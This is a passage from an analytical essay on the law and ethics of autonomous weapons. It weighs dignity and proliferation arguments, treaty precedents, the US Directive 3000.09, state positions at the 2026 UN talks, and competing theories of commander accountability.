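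This is the best legal argument for the ban on anti-personnel weapons, and it applies to soldiers as well as civilians, but it depends heavily on what machines can do. Sharkey doubts that they will ever understand social situations well enough, partly because nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer, who support a ban, consider it unlikely but possible that machines will learn to distinguish civilians from combatants well enough. They warn campaigners that objecting to weapons because they are indiscriminate makes discriminating ones acceptable. This objection might also lead only to restrictions, such as limiting the weapons to the high seas. They advise campaigners to put human dignity first.

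### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, did much to bring dignity into the debate. In his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, which Human Rights Watch quotes, he wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have powers of life and death over people. Elsewhere he called killing by such machines "death by algorithm" and compared it to the treatment of pests.

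As Sharkey summarises it, Heyns (2017) argued that using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control would be wrong even if they obeyed humanitarian law better than soldiers do. The target becomes an object to destroy and loses any chance of appealing to an enemy's humanity. Heyns also thought that the people in whose name the weapon kills lose the opportunity to make a moral decision.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reached a similar position through the law. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) defends a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force by itself. As Sharkey explains, Asaro thinks that the rules of war, unlike those of chess, need interpretation, and that humanitarian law presupposes human agents who can interpret them. He wants a new principle that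 taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgement.

The ICRC has moved towards this view in public but has kept it separate from its legal analysis. It excluded ethics from the scope of its December 2025 paper, though it said in passing that anti-personnel autonomous weapons are ethically unacceptable. The joint appeal it published on 25 August 2026 more bluntly calls the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" that the world is dangerously close to crossing.

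Critics object that a soldier killed by a shell or a mine gets no recognition as a person either. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, argued in a 2018 essay for an ICRC blog that if dignity rests on our capacity to make our own choices, then every weapon that kills us violates it, including missiles and air strikes. If it rests instead on the high rank of human beings, so that nothing lower may kill us, then a virus that kills us violates our dignity too, which seems absurd. Baker adds that armed forces will probably prefer weapons that can run either autonomously or by remote control, so outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a given death violated anyone's dignity.

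Rosert and Sauer reply to the version of this objection put as "when you are dead, you are dead". They think the manner of death matters to the victim, whom the machine reduces to a data point. They think it matters even more to the society that does the killing, which may lose touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier has to carry the burden. *Crimes of Dispassion* likewise argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as those they target.

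The reply about society is the better of the two. A gunner who fires at map coordinates may know nothing about the people there, so it is hard to see what recognition his victims receive. But he still has to fire, and he can refuse. Heyns's more careful claim also helps. He objected that delegation removes a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", which does not imply that every existing weapon allows one. The mine is an awkward example for the critics because most states have banned anti-personnel mines, although they did so because of the mines' indiscriminate effects, not out of concern for dignity.

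On Heyns's and Asaro's accounts, the dignity argument would survive better technology, because even a flawless machine should not be entrusted with the choice to kill. Kahn (2022) disagrees in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, arguing that a weapon meets the basic standard of respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would. That makes dignity partly an engineering problem. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that these weapons might even be preferable from the standpoint of dignity if they made killing more humane.

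The dignity argument is also hard to use in defence of the two-tier design, which would still permit an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with four people inside. Those people would die because a sensor matched a profile, just as an infantryman would, and Rosert and Sauer insist that combatants have dignity too. A supporter can reply that the profile describes a vehicle and that nobody has reduced the crew to data. That distinction is real, but it would probably mean little to the crew. Taking dignity seriously seems to require a wider ban than the ICRC proposes. In its legal paper, the ICRC also insists that a human always makes the decision to attack, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that machines decide who dies. The complaint should instead be that people decide to kill whoever fits a description. Sharkey, who supports a ban, concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique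 in compromising dignity and that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone.

### Weapons that spread

Much of what makes a drone autonomous is software, which costs almost nothing to copy. In 2016, Human Rights Watch gave only a footnote to the danger of an arms race and of these weapons spreading to dictatorships and armed groups with little regard for the law. The ICRC gave the danger more attention ten years later. It expects that people would acquire, modify and misuse anti-personnel autonomous weapons, as they have other weapons, and that criminals and terrorists might use them. Police forces might also use them, but human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a test the ICRC thinks such weapons would be unlikely to meet.

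Improvements in the technology strengthen this argument, because a more capable and reliable weapon is more useful to a militia or a secret police force. They also strengthen a related concern that Sharkey reports, that governments will go to war more readily when they can avoid risking their own soldiers. A treaty offers only partial protection, because armed groups will not sign it and it cannot recall software already in circulation. But it could reduce the number of states that develop anti-personnel systems, and so the number of designs available to copy.

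### What earlier treaties did

Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that states had often banned weapons because people could not control them, even though no arms treaty had used the phrase "meaningful human control". The oldest example it gave is the Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines. States agreed to put a time limit on an autonomous weapon by not laying unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

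The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a closer parallel because its prohibition depends on whether a person decides when the mine goes off. It prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but allows a soldier to detonate a mine by remote control. A Claymore mine, which fires fragments in one direction, is therefore legal when a soldier triggers it but illegal when fitted with a tripwire.

Human Rights Watch's other examples, biological and chemical weapons, fit less well. In 1969 the UN General Assembly condemned their use by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions, partly because their effects were "often uncontrollable and unpredictable". But the person who releases a gas chooses the moment and the first target, and loses control only afterwards. The user of an autonomous weapon gives up the choice of target, though the warhead may be ordinary. The precedent therefore supports the ban on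 unpredictable weapons better than it supports a general duty of control.

The ICRC draws a lesson from how states regulated landmines. They adopted restrictions in 1980, found them inadequate, and added requirements such as fencing and monitoring in 1996. The following year most of them banned anti-personnel mines, while mines that target vehicles remained lawful. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions makes a similar distinction. It exempts certain weapons that contain fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. Some of these are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. States therefore have experience with the two-tier approach of prohibiting weapons that target people and setting conditions on those that target objects, but this precedent does not support banning every autonomous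 weapon.

The ICRC considers the most successful bans to be those adopted before anyone had fielded the weapon, such as the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because no army had to give up anything it relied on. Landmines have not disappeared, because military powers are reluctant to renounce them before their rivals do. It is too late to ban autonomous weapons in general before anyone fields them, as Stop Killer Robots reports that armies are now deploying them, including in Ukraine. The ICRC believes there is still time to do so for anti-personnel systems, because armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects. The ban on targeting people is therefore the most urgent part of the proposal, and it was one of the two provisions missing from the experts' draft.

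## The case that existing law and human judgement suffice

Many opponents of a new treaty agree that people should decide when to use force. They object to making human control a separate legal duty because they think the law on attacks already requires the human judgement that matters. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) pose a question that advocates of such a duty have to answer. If a commander could use an autonomous weapon in full compliance with humanitarian law, what problem would an additional rule solve?

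### Why Washington says "judgment"

The United States relies on a national policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the first version in November 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted that version, describes the January 2023 text as the first major update. The 2023 text still appears to be in force. The Congressional Research Service treated it as current policy in March 2026, and GlobalSpec, a vendor of technical standards, listed no later version that June.

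A US government white paper of August 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service says that "judgement" in the directive means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The difference between judgement and control matters most after launch, when a pilot has already judged whether to attack but may no longer control the missile. American diplomats defended their formula at the April 2016 meeting in Geneva, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016).

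The drawback of this flexibility is that the directive never defines "appropriate" or sets a minimum. Its substance is mostly the procedures that a weapon must go through.

### Testing, review and approval

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the line between them depends on who picks the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank. A "fire and forget" missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make the missile likely to encounter only the targets they selected.

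Engineers must test both kinds under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. Much of this resembles what Roff and Moyes ask for under predictability and transparency.

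Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of acquisition for the second. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings later change substantially, the officials must review it again.

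The main exemptions are for defence. A ship's Phalanx gun needs no senior review, because sailors supervise it and it fires at incoming missiles and aircraft. A Harpy would need both approvals, since its users choose only a class of radar. A weapon that searched for people would also need both, but the directive does not prohibit it. This is the directive's clearest difference from the ICRC's proposal. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

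The reviewers also have a lot of discretion. A commander who intended a nine-hour search over an inhabited region would satisfy the requirement that the weapon's time and area match her intentions. She would still have to obey the law of war, but the dispute is about whether that law is adequate.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a defence official replied that he could not comment on individual systems. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) were more positive about the revision, and thought its flowchart and new working group had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, though it added no major new limits. Congress has since required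 yearly reports to its defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of these weapons, and notice of any waiver. That improves oversight within the United States, but other governments will learn little if the reports stay confidential.

### What an extra rule would add

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views of human control. In the first, control is a principle for designing and using weapons so that commanders can comply with existing law, and the rules are the same whether a soldier strikes a blow, fires from a drone or activates an autonomous weapon. The second, which they call maximalist, treats control as a separate requirement, so that a weapon that could satisfy every existing rule would still be illegal if people lacked control over it.

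Opponents of a new standard consider it either unnecessary or risky. If meaningful human control only restates the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, a treaty need not mention it. If it goes further, it might forbid an attack that those duties allow, or even one that they favour. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, quotes the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who consider the standard in some respects "quite at odds" with the structure of the law of war. She also quotes a warning from the chair's report on the 2015 expert meeting that using the standard as a legal criterion could make the law on targeting more ambiguous.

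Britain took a related position in 2016. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the British government ruled out new international law and considered legal reviews of new weapons sufficient. Article 36 objected that this leaves the decision to the governments that want to acquire the weapons. Roff's objection, in her 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, was that a legal review covers only whether armed forces can use a weapon lawfully, whereas human control involves wider considerations. A weapon might pass its review because it has a lawful use at sea, but a commander would learn very little from that about using it near a town.

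Horowitz and Scharre answer part of their own question by listing three concerns that advocates say existing law does not explicitly address: that nobody will be accountable for an error, that people will stop taking moral responsibility for killing, and that a weapon may be uncontrollable when it fails. The third is the most useful reply to the charge that meaningful human control is redundant. A weapon might be lawful when it works properly and still attack many wrong targets when it malfunctions. Humanitarian law requires precautions but has no detailed rules on how reliable a weapon must be. The US directive partly fills that gap for the United States.

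### Weapons that nobody can call back

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro helped found, proposed minimum standards for human control. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a way to stop the attack quickly. Scharre replied that year, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, that a strict reading would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. Nobody can call back a thrown rock, and soldiers have long fired at places they could not see.

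The 2015 primer supports this reply with examples of how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers to know what is there, and a computer then guides the missile. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may be carrying out a decision that lawyers, staff officers and a commander have already made. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire without human approval of each shot. Horowitz and Scharre consider people to be in control in all these cases. The fighter pilot, unlike someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, combines the sensor data with what he knows about the weapon and the situation to reach a judgement.

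They conclude that meaningful human control has three components. First, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors must have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively. No one person has to know everything. A pilot, for example, may rely on a colleague who chose the target, and each is then responsible for their own part.

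This is close to Roff and Moyes's account, which appeared a year later, but less demanding about what happens after launch. Horowitz and Scharre reject a general requirement that people be able to abort or redirect a weapon, which they say is neither feasible nor supported by precedent. They also prefer Article 36's demand for "adequate" information to the robot arms control committee's demand for full awareness. The catapult argument is therefore effective against a strict standard but weak against moderate ones. The ICRC asks for supervision only as far as feasible, and the Roff and Moyes briefing allows for an automatic cut-off.

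In their primer, Horowitz and Scharre say that no definition of control is practical if it rules out weapons that armed forces use without controversy. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants governments to agree, but it makes current practice the measure of acceptable control, which makes it hard to use the standard to show that a familiar practice is wrong. Horowitz and Scharre did not claim to have settled the matter, and CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) took no position on whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control.

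The comparison with homing missiles is also weaker than it first seems, because a missile may leave its user's control but still fly towards an aircraft that the pilot chose, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon also gives up the choice of the particular target. Scharre himself thinks this difference is important, and the US directive depends on it.

Scharre's history of such weapons gives the opponents of new rules better support. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The Navy retired it in the 1990s, and naval officers told Scharre that nobody had properly understood how to use it. They needed to know roughly where the Soviet ships were to know where to fire it, and with precise knowledge they could have used an ordinary homing missile. The United States later developed a loitering munition called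 LOCAAS but never deployed it, and a newer version put a person in the loop. The Harop, the successor to the Harpy, also lets a person select the target.

Scharre asked in 2014 why so few countries had bought weapons like the Harpy. He answered that commanders don't want to waste expensive munitions, hit their own side or escalate a conflict by accident, so they have strong reasons to keep people involved even without a treaty requiring it. But he also wrote that those reasons might not be enough if an enemy jams the communications link, because a force must then either limit its drones to targets that people have already selected or let them search for others. The 2015 primer adds that the desire to keep pace with rivals could lead armed forces to accept less control. Even a force that wants control may not have it. US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003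 and killed the pilots, partly because people did not fully understand how the system worked.

### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

Some critics of strict human control appeal to the same humanitarian aims as its supporters. Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, imagines a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a crewed bomber. The bomber involves more direct human control, but the munition may be safer for everyone because its accuracy reduces the need for a large explosion and it keeps the attacker's own people out of danger. She thinks autonomous weapons might bring similar benefits, and that states should reject any definition of control that increases the risk to soldiers and civilians.

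Crootof thinks meaningful human control could usefully add to existing law, as long as the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution remain the minimum. More control often helps a commander take precautions. But where it would slow a defence against an incoming missile, or cause more harm than a precise weapon would, she wants the existing duties to prevail.

Human weaknesses support the case for machines in some settings. Heller (2023), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, discusses cognitive biases, physiological limits, negative emotions and social biases as human limits. He compares meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", an alternative that emphasises having people establish that a weapon is fit for use before deployment. An exhausted or angry soldier may make a worse decision than a well-tested machine, and requiring his approval would not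 necessarily protect anyone.

Roff objects to the argument from precision, although she too thinks it wrong to prefer an inaccurate weapon just because a person fires it. She calls autonomy a behaviour, which has nothing to do with how accurately a munition flies. An army could build an autonomous system that drops unguided bombs. Crootof's example concerns how accurately a guided missile hits targets that people picked, so it provides little evidence of how well a machine would pick them, which is the evidence the humanitarian argument needs. The example is still a good reason not to insist on human control where that control would clearly increase the danger to civilians.

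### Whether a fixed rule would age badly

A rule based on what machines cannot do may become outdated once they can. Horowitz (2016) wrote that robots able to tell a person holding a rifle from a person holding a stick still seemed to be on the horizon, but that the technology was advancing quickly. A treaty would be hard to update, whereas the Defense Department can revise its directive without the agreement of 128 governments.

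The objection that a new rule would tie governments to the technology of the day applies mainly to specific prohibitions. "Meaningful human control" is vague, and Crootof thinks vagueness helps a rule survive changes in technology. Existing law already bans indiscriminate weapons in similarly broad terms, and governments can apply the ban to inventions its drafters never imagined. But broad terms also leave a lot of room for disagreement. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate, the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently illegal. Opponents of the standard therefore can't easily argue both that it is too vague to apply and that it would become outdated.

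The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is more vulnerable to this objection, since it would apply no matter how good sensors became. National policy has the opposite problem, because a department can loosen its rules as easily as it can tighten them. US law requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the change, which is much less than a treaty would demand.

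### Russia and Türkiye

Governments that reject new legal standards disagree about the purpose of human control. In September 2026, Russia told delegates preparing for the November conference that human control is an important part of ensuring compliance with humanitarian law. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its representative said states should decide on the "specific forms and methods" themselves. He saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and thought autonomous weapons had large humanitarian advantages.

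Russia accepts the principle but offers nothing that another government could check. The United States also leaves a lot to national discretion, but it has published procedures that Congress and outsiders can at least use to judge the department's conduct.

Türkiye is more concerned with the legal status of the words. On 4 September 2026, just before the GGE adopted its report, it put on record that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". According to a machine-made UN transcript, Türkiye's representative also said that they do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A government can hold this view and still impose stricter rules on its own forces than it believes the law requires. This view would prevent other states from treating those rules as a legal obligation.

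Not all American officers favour the official formula. DiNapoli (2026), who was a major when he wrote *The End of the Loop*, argues in it that the Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control of artificial intelligence.

### Whether the two formulas differ

Roff's December 2016 paper, *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?*, compared the American wording with Article 36's. She later summarised its conclusion as the two formulas "essentially saying the same thing". The US military's Law of War Manual states that the duties of distinction and proportionality apply to persons, not weapons, which is also the starting point for meaningful human control. Roff found a further parallel in American military doctrine, where "positive control" means assurance that forces will carry out authorised instructions and "negative control" means preventing unauthorised use. She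 thought both concern authority, and that the difficult question is how far a commander may delegate a task to a machine.

If Roff is right, the dispute over the words matters less than it seems to, but this does not make the US position more permissive. Article 36 summarises the December paper as saying that serious limits on deploying autonomous weapons follow once we accept that people must make the judgements required by law. A government cannot avoid those limits by using the word "judgment", because a commander can hardly judge an attack whose likely effects she does not know. The formulas can still differ in practice, because the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment.

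States can also agree on general principles while reading the law differently. Türkiye said that "must" in the GGE's text reflects only the obligations each state already has. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that the provisions using "must" reflect customary law binding on all states. The same provision may therefore require different things of two armies fighting side by side. At the September preparatory meeting, Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law.

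This is a strong reply to the claim that existing law suffices, but a treaty containing only a general duty of human control would not solve the problem. Crootof imagines a state that accepts meaningful human control but considers a weapon's original programming enough. Limits on where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what would leave governments less room to interpret the duty differently.

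## Tools or agents: the briefing's argument about accountability

A duty of human control would mean little if nobody were held accountable for breaking it, and many writers doubt that anyone could be held accountable for what an autonomous weapon does. Roff and Moyes trace many of these doubts to a drift in how people approach the weapons, "from treating them as tools to treating them as moral or legal agents". Their passage in the briefing is only a few sentences long and leaves most of the reasoning unstated, but the argument seems to run as follows.

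1. The law on attacks addresses people, not weapons.
2. A weapon cannot intend anything or obey an order as a soldier does, and nobody can punish it.
3. Anyone who asks who will answer for the machine's decision has already assumed that the machine made one.
4. Once people accept that assumption, leaving the machine to judge whether a strike is lawful looks like ordinary delegation, although the law requires a person to make that judgement.
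5. Investigators should therefore treat the weapon as a tool, and ask who used it and what that person knew.

Roff and Moyes state outright that the law addresses people, and they remark in passing that an autonomous weapon is not a moral or legal agent. They also make a claim close to the fourth step, that treating weapons as agents itself tends to breach the requirement for human judgement over each attack. They do not state the third step, but the argument needs it, because otherwise careless talk about weapons would have no bearing on who is responsible for them.

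The first two steps are fairly safe, and people on both sides of the treaty debate accept them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot tell civilians from soldiers, partly by arguing that critics misunderstand distinction, which is a duty of combatants. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons but does not require the weapons to have intentions. He concludes that nobody may use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand. Government experts at the UN talks have also adopted the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines.

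The third step is harder to assess. People do talk about these systems as if they were agents. A commentator in Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, complains that no court can summon "the entity that determines who dies", meaning AI targeting software. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. But this language need not mislead anyone. A pilot can say that her missile "decided" to follow a flare and still accept responsibility for firing it. The third step applies only to people who take such language more literally than that, and Roff and Moyes do not show how many do.

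### A crime, a subordinate and a commander

Command responsibility makes a commander liable for crimes her subordinates commit, even if she never ordered or wanted them. Suppose soldiers in a captain's company shoot some prisoners. Spadaro writes that to convict the captain, a prosecutor must prove that the soldiers committed a complete crime, including its mental element, and that they were her subordinates and under her effective control. In the trial of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them to the authorities. The prosecutor must also prove that the captain knew or should have known about the crimes, and that she failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or to punish the soldiers.

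Now suppose the captain launches a loitering munition and it hits a bus full of civilians. The prosecution fails at the start because a munition cannot have the state of mind that a war crime requires, so no subordinate has committed a crime for which the captain could be held responsible.

Effective control is a problem too. The judges in the Bemba case listed signs of it, including the power to promote, discipline and investigate troops, and whether the commander represents the ideology the troops follow. Spadaro reports that Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, nonetheless think a person's control over an autonomous weapon resembles a commander's control over soldiers. A commander can withdraw the weapon, replace it, or limit its area and targets. Spadaro replies that armies make such decisions about every weapon they own, yet nobody proposes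 to call those other weapons subordinates. The captain also could not punish the munition afterwards, or deter it beforehand by threatening punishment.

The doctrine still covers the people involved in using the weapon. If an operator deliberately sends the munition at civilians and the captain does nothing about it, she is liable in the usual way. If the operator made an innocent mistake, there is again no underlying crime. Spadaro adds that the doctrine still helps determine what superiors must do to prevent war crimes when their forces use these weapons. *Command Responsibility* (2021), an article in an American national security journal, uses the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control.

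All this makes Roff and Moyes's remedy rather odd. They accurately describe command responsibility, including the need for effective control over subordinates, but then say that viewing the weapons as tools rather than agents would let lawyers use "this existing framework" to put human control into practice. Command responsibility, the central doctrine in that framework, requires a subordinate, and a tool is not a subordinate. The framework also covers commanders who directly order a crime, which fits the use of a tool better. They suggest strict liability, recklessness or dereliction of duty in case the framework proves insufficient, so the mistake does not defeat their argument.

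There is another reason not to extend the doctrine to machines. Roff and Moyes note that a commander who lacks effective control over her subordinates cannot be liable for failing to stop them. This is fair to a captain whose troops have mutinied. But if the same rule applied to weapons, it would protect a commander who launched one she could not control, which is nearly the opposite of the standard's purpose.

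### Geoffrey Corn's new recruit

Roff and Moyes mention several other accounts of accountability and treat two of them unfairly. One is by Geoffrey Corn, an American specialist in the law of war. They accuse him of side-stepping the problem by demanding that an autonomous weapon be subordinate to responsible command, as a soldier is, without establishing how that could happen. They were citing a 2014 paper that Anderson (2014), welcoming it in a short notice, *Readings*, called "a relatively rough working draft". In the published chapter (Corn 2016, in *Autonomous weapons systems*), Corn says a good deal about how it could happen.

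Corn starts from the claim that soldiers are autonomous weapon systems. They reason for themselves in combat, and no amount of training guarantees that they will reason well. Armies send them to fight anyway, because training and discipline under responsible command give enough confidence that they will obey the law. Corn thinks armies should require at least the same confidence in a weapon that is able to reason.

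Corn says the comparison fails in one respect, which is that a unit commander goes on training her soldiers after they arrive and sets the tone of the unit, but has no such influence over software. The nearest human equivalent is a recruit who goes straight from initial training into battle, and even he will pick up something of the unit's culture. The commander has to take the weapon's abilities on faith, so Corn wants most of the work done before anyone fields it. The armed forces must define the weapon's task and purpose precisely, the government must set standards it has to meet, and lawyers who understand the software must review it. He wants these standards to give more confidence than an army has in a new soldier, partly because engineers can look for faults in a program, whereas faults in a person may stay hidden until he kills someone. That seems optimistic for systems that learn,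 because engineers often cannot explain their outputs.

Corn wants criminal liability to move to the earlier period as well. Under what he calls procurement responsibility, the official who approved a weapon would be liable for a violation if the approval process had been objectively inadequate. He admits that existing doctrine will not support this, because procurement officials seldom command anyone. The proposal is still better than the briefing suggests, because it holds a particular person liable for a specific failure. It also does not require the weapon to be an agent, and Corn himself calls the weapon "a piece of equipment" in a footnote.

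Corn's account gives the commander in the field too small a role. He holds her liable if she intends to break the law, but otherwise he expects her to follow the criteria for using the weapon and to have little further influence on what it does. Yet she still chooses where and when to use it, which can determine whether civilians are near the target. Corn himself doubts that commanders will want such weapons, because they rely on subordinates they have come to trust.

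### Jens Ohlin and the combatant's stance

Jens Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, argues in *The Combatant's Stance* (2016) that a commander can be liable for war crimes by an autonomous weapon whether or not the weapon is a moral agent. Roff and Moyes wrongly cite him for the view that commanders may not be responsible for such crimes, and that they might at most be responsible for recklessness. Ohlin does think that recklessness causes difficulties, but his main point is that the weapon's moral status and the commander's liability are separate questions.

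Ohlin imagines a weapon so sophisticated that an opposing soldier, watching from a distance, could not tell its behaviour from a human fighter's. The soldier cannot inspect its program, so to predict what it will do, he has to think of it as wanting to win and believing, for example, that he is behind a wall. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued that people can explain a chess computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, without settling whether it really has any. Ohlin calls the soldier's way of thinking the combatant's stance, which gives his paper its title, and he says explicitly that adopting it does not make the weapon a responsible agent.

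This usefully corrects the briefing by showing that it can be sensible to talk about a weapon as an agent. An infantryman under fire has good reason to ask what the machine is trying to do. But the same language causes problems when a commander or a court uses it to decide whose judgement the law requires.

Ohlin bases his answer to the question of liability on trials of people who committed crimes through organisations. Adolf Eichmann ran much of the bureaucracy of the Holocaust but did not kill his victims with his own hands. An Israeli court held that he had driven the machine and was not just a cog in it. The German jurist Claus Roxin developed this into a general theory that someone who controls an organisation commits a crime through it if the organisation carries out orders as a matter of course and its members are replaceable. Ohlin proposes to apply the theory to actual machines.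 He argues that a weapon's freedom to choose particular targets is no obstacle, because bureaucracies also have discretion over details, while the person in charge controls whether the crime happens at all.

Some legal systems once allowed such a conviction only if the instrument was innocent, such as a child or someone who was insane. Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, a person can commit a crime through another "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". A commander who uses a weapon to murder civilians is therefore guilty even if a court or philosopher later concludes that the weapon is guilty too.

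If Ohlin is right, treating the weapon as an agent does not by itself free anyone of responsibility, and the briefing exaggerates how much accountability depends on the choice between tool and agent. His argument works best for a commander who wants the crime to happen, as Eichmann did. Ohlin expects such cases to be rare.

### Trained marine mammals

In an unpublished manuscript, which the briefing summarises in two sentences, Roff suggested that advanced autonomous weapons might, in the near term, be comparable to the marine mammals that some forces use for surveillance, detecting divers and locating mines. An operator or commander who failed to train and care for her animal properly could then be accountable for dereliction of duty.

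The comparison with animals has an advantage over command responsibility. An animal acts in ways that nobody specified in detail, but the fault lies entirely with its handler, so a court can ask whether she neglected her duties without first finding that the animal committed a crime.

The animal comparison also fits poorly with the claim that the weapons are tools. A dolphin is not a legal agent, but unlike a hammer, it learns and can refuse to cooperate. The comparison therefore seems to place autonomous weapons between tools and agents, although the briefing otherwise presents a choice between the two. The duty it describes may also fall on the wrong person. A handler works with her animal for a long time, whereas a commander receives a finished weapon and, as Corn points out, can hardly influence how it behaves. Most of the "training" happens at the manufacturer. Finally, the animals in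 Roff's example search for things, so if one makes a mistake, a person can usually check before anyone uses force.

Roff and Moyes want sanctions to fit the harm, and by that standard dereliction of duty might also be too mild a charge for destroying a full bus.

### Liability for one's own attack

A simpler approach is to treat the strike as the commander's own act. Ohlin reports that Marco Sassòli, a specialist in humanitarian law, compares the commander of a robot to one who sends a pilot to bomb a military headquarters that turns out to be a kindergarten. Sassòli thinks it equally fair to hold either commander accountable. Strictly speaking, this is direct responsibility rather than command responsibility, because the robot is an instrument like any other weapon.

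This fits the tool view much better than the doctrine Roff and Moyes chose. It also avoids rewarding a commander for giving up control, since launching a weapon she cannot control is part of what she did wrong. The kindergarten example shows whom to investigate, but it does not show that the commander is guilty. The result of the investigation depends on what she knew, and she may have had excellent reasons to believe the building was a headquarters.

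In the typical case she will have known that there was a serious chance of an unlawful strike and gone ahead. Roff and Moyes overstate the problem when they say that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness of this kind during hostilities. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided", and Ohlin reports that lawyers disagree about what this allows. Some, especially those trained in civil law countries, count consciously accepting the risk of a bad outcome as a form of intent, though lawyers trained in the common law usually do not. Others argue that the words "unless otherwise provided" let in lower standards from customary law.

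Outside the Rome Statute, the case for prosecuting recklessness is stronger. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, recklessness is enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, but ordinary negligence is not. Ohlin also cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, to support the view that some war crimes require less than full intent. The ICC does not have to follow that tribunal, but a prosecutor could still make the argument, and in some courts it would be quite a good one.

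Ohlin's own complaint is that international criminal law lacks an equivalent of manslaughter, so a court would have to convict a reckless commander of the same crime as one who deliberately killed civilians. He considers this unfair because a conviction should reflect how culpable a person was, and he does not think a lighter sentence would correct it.

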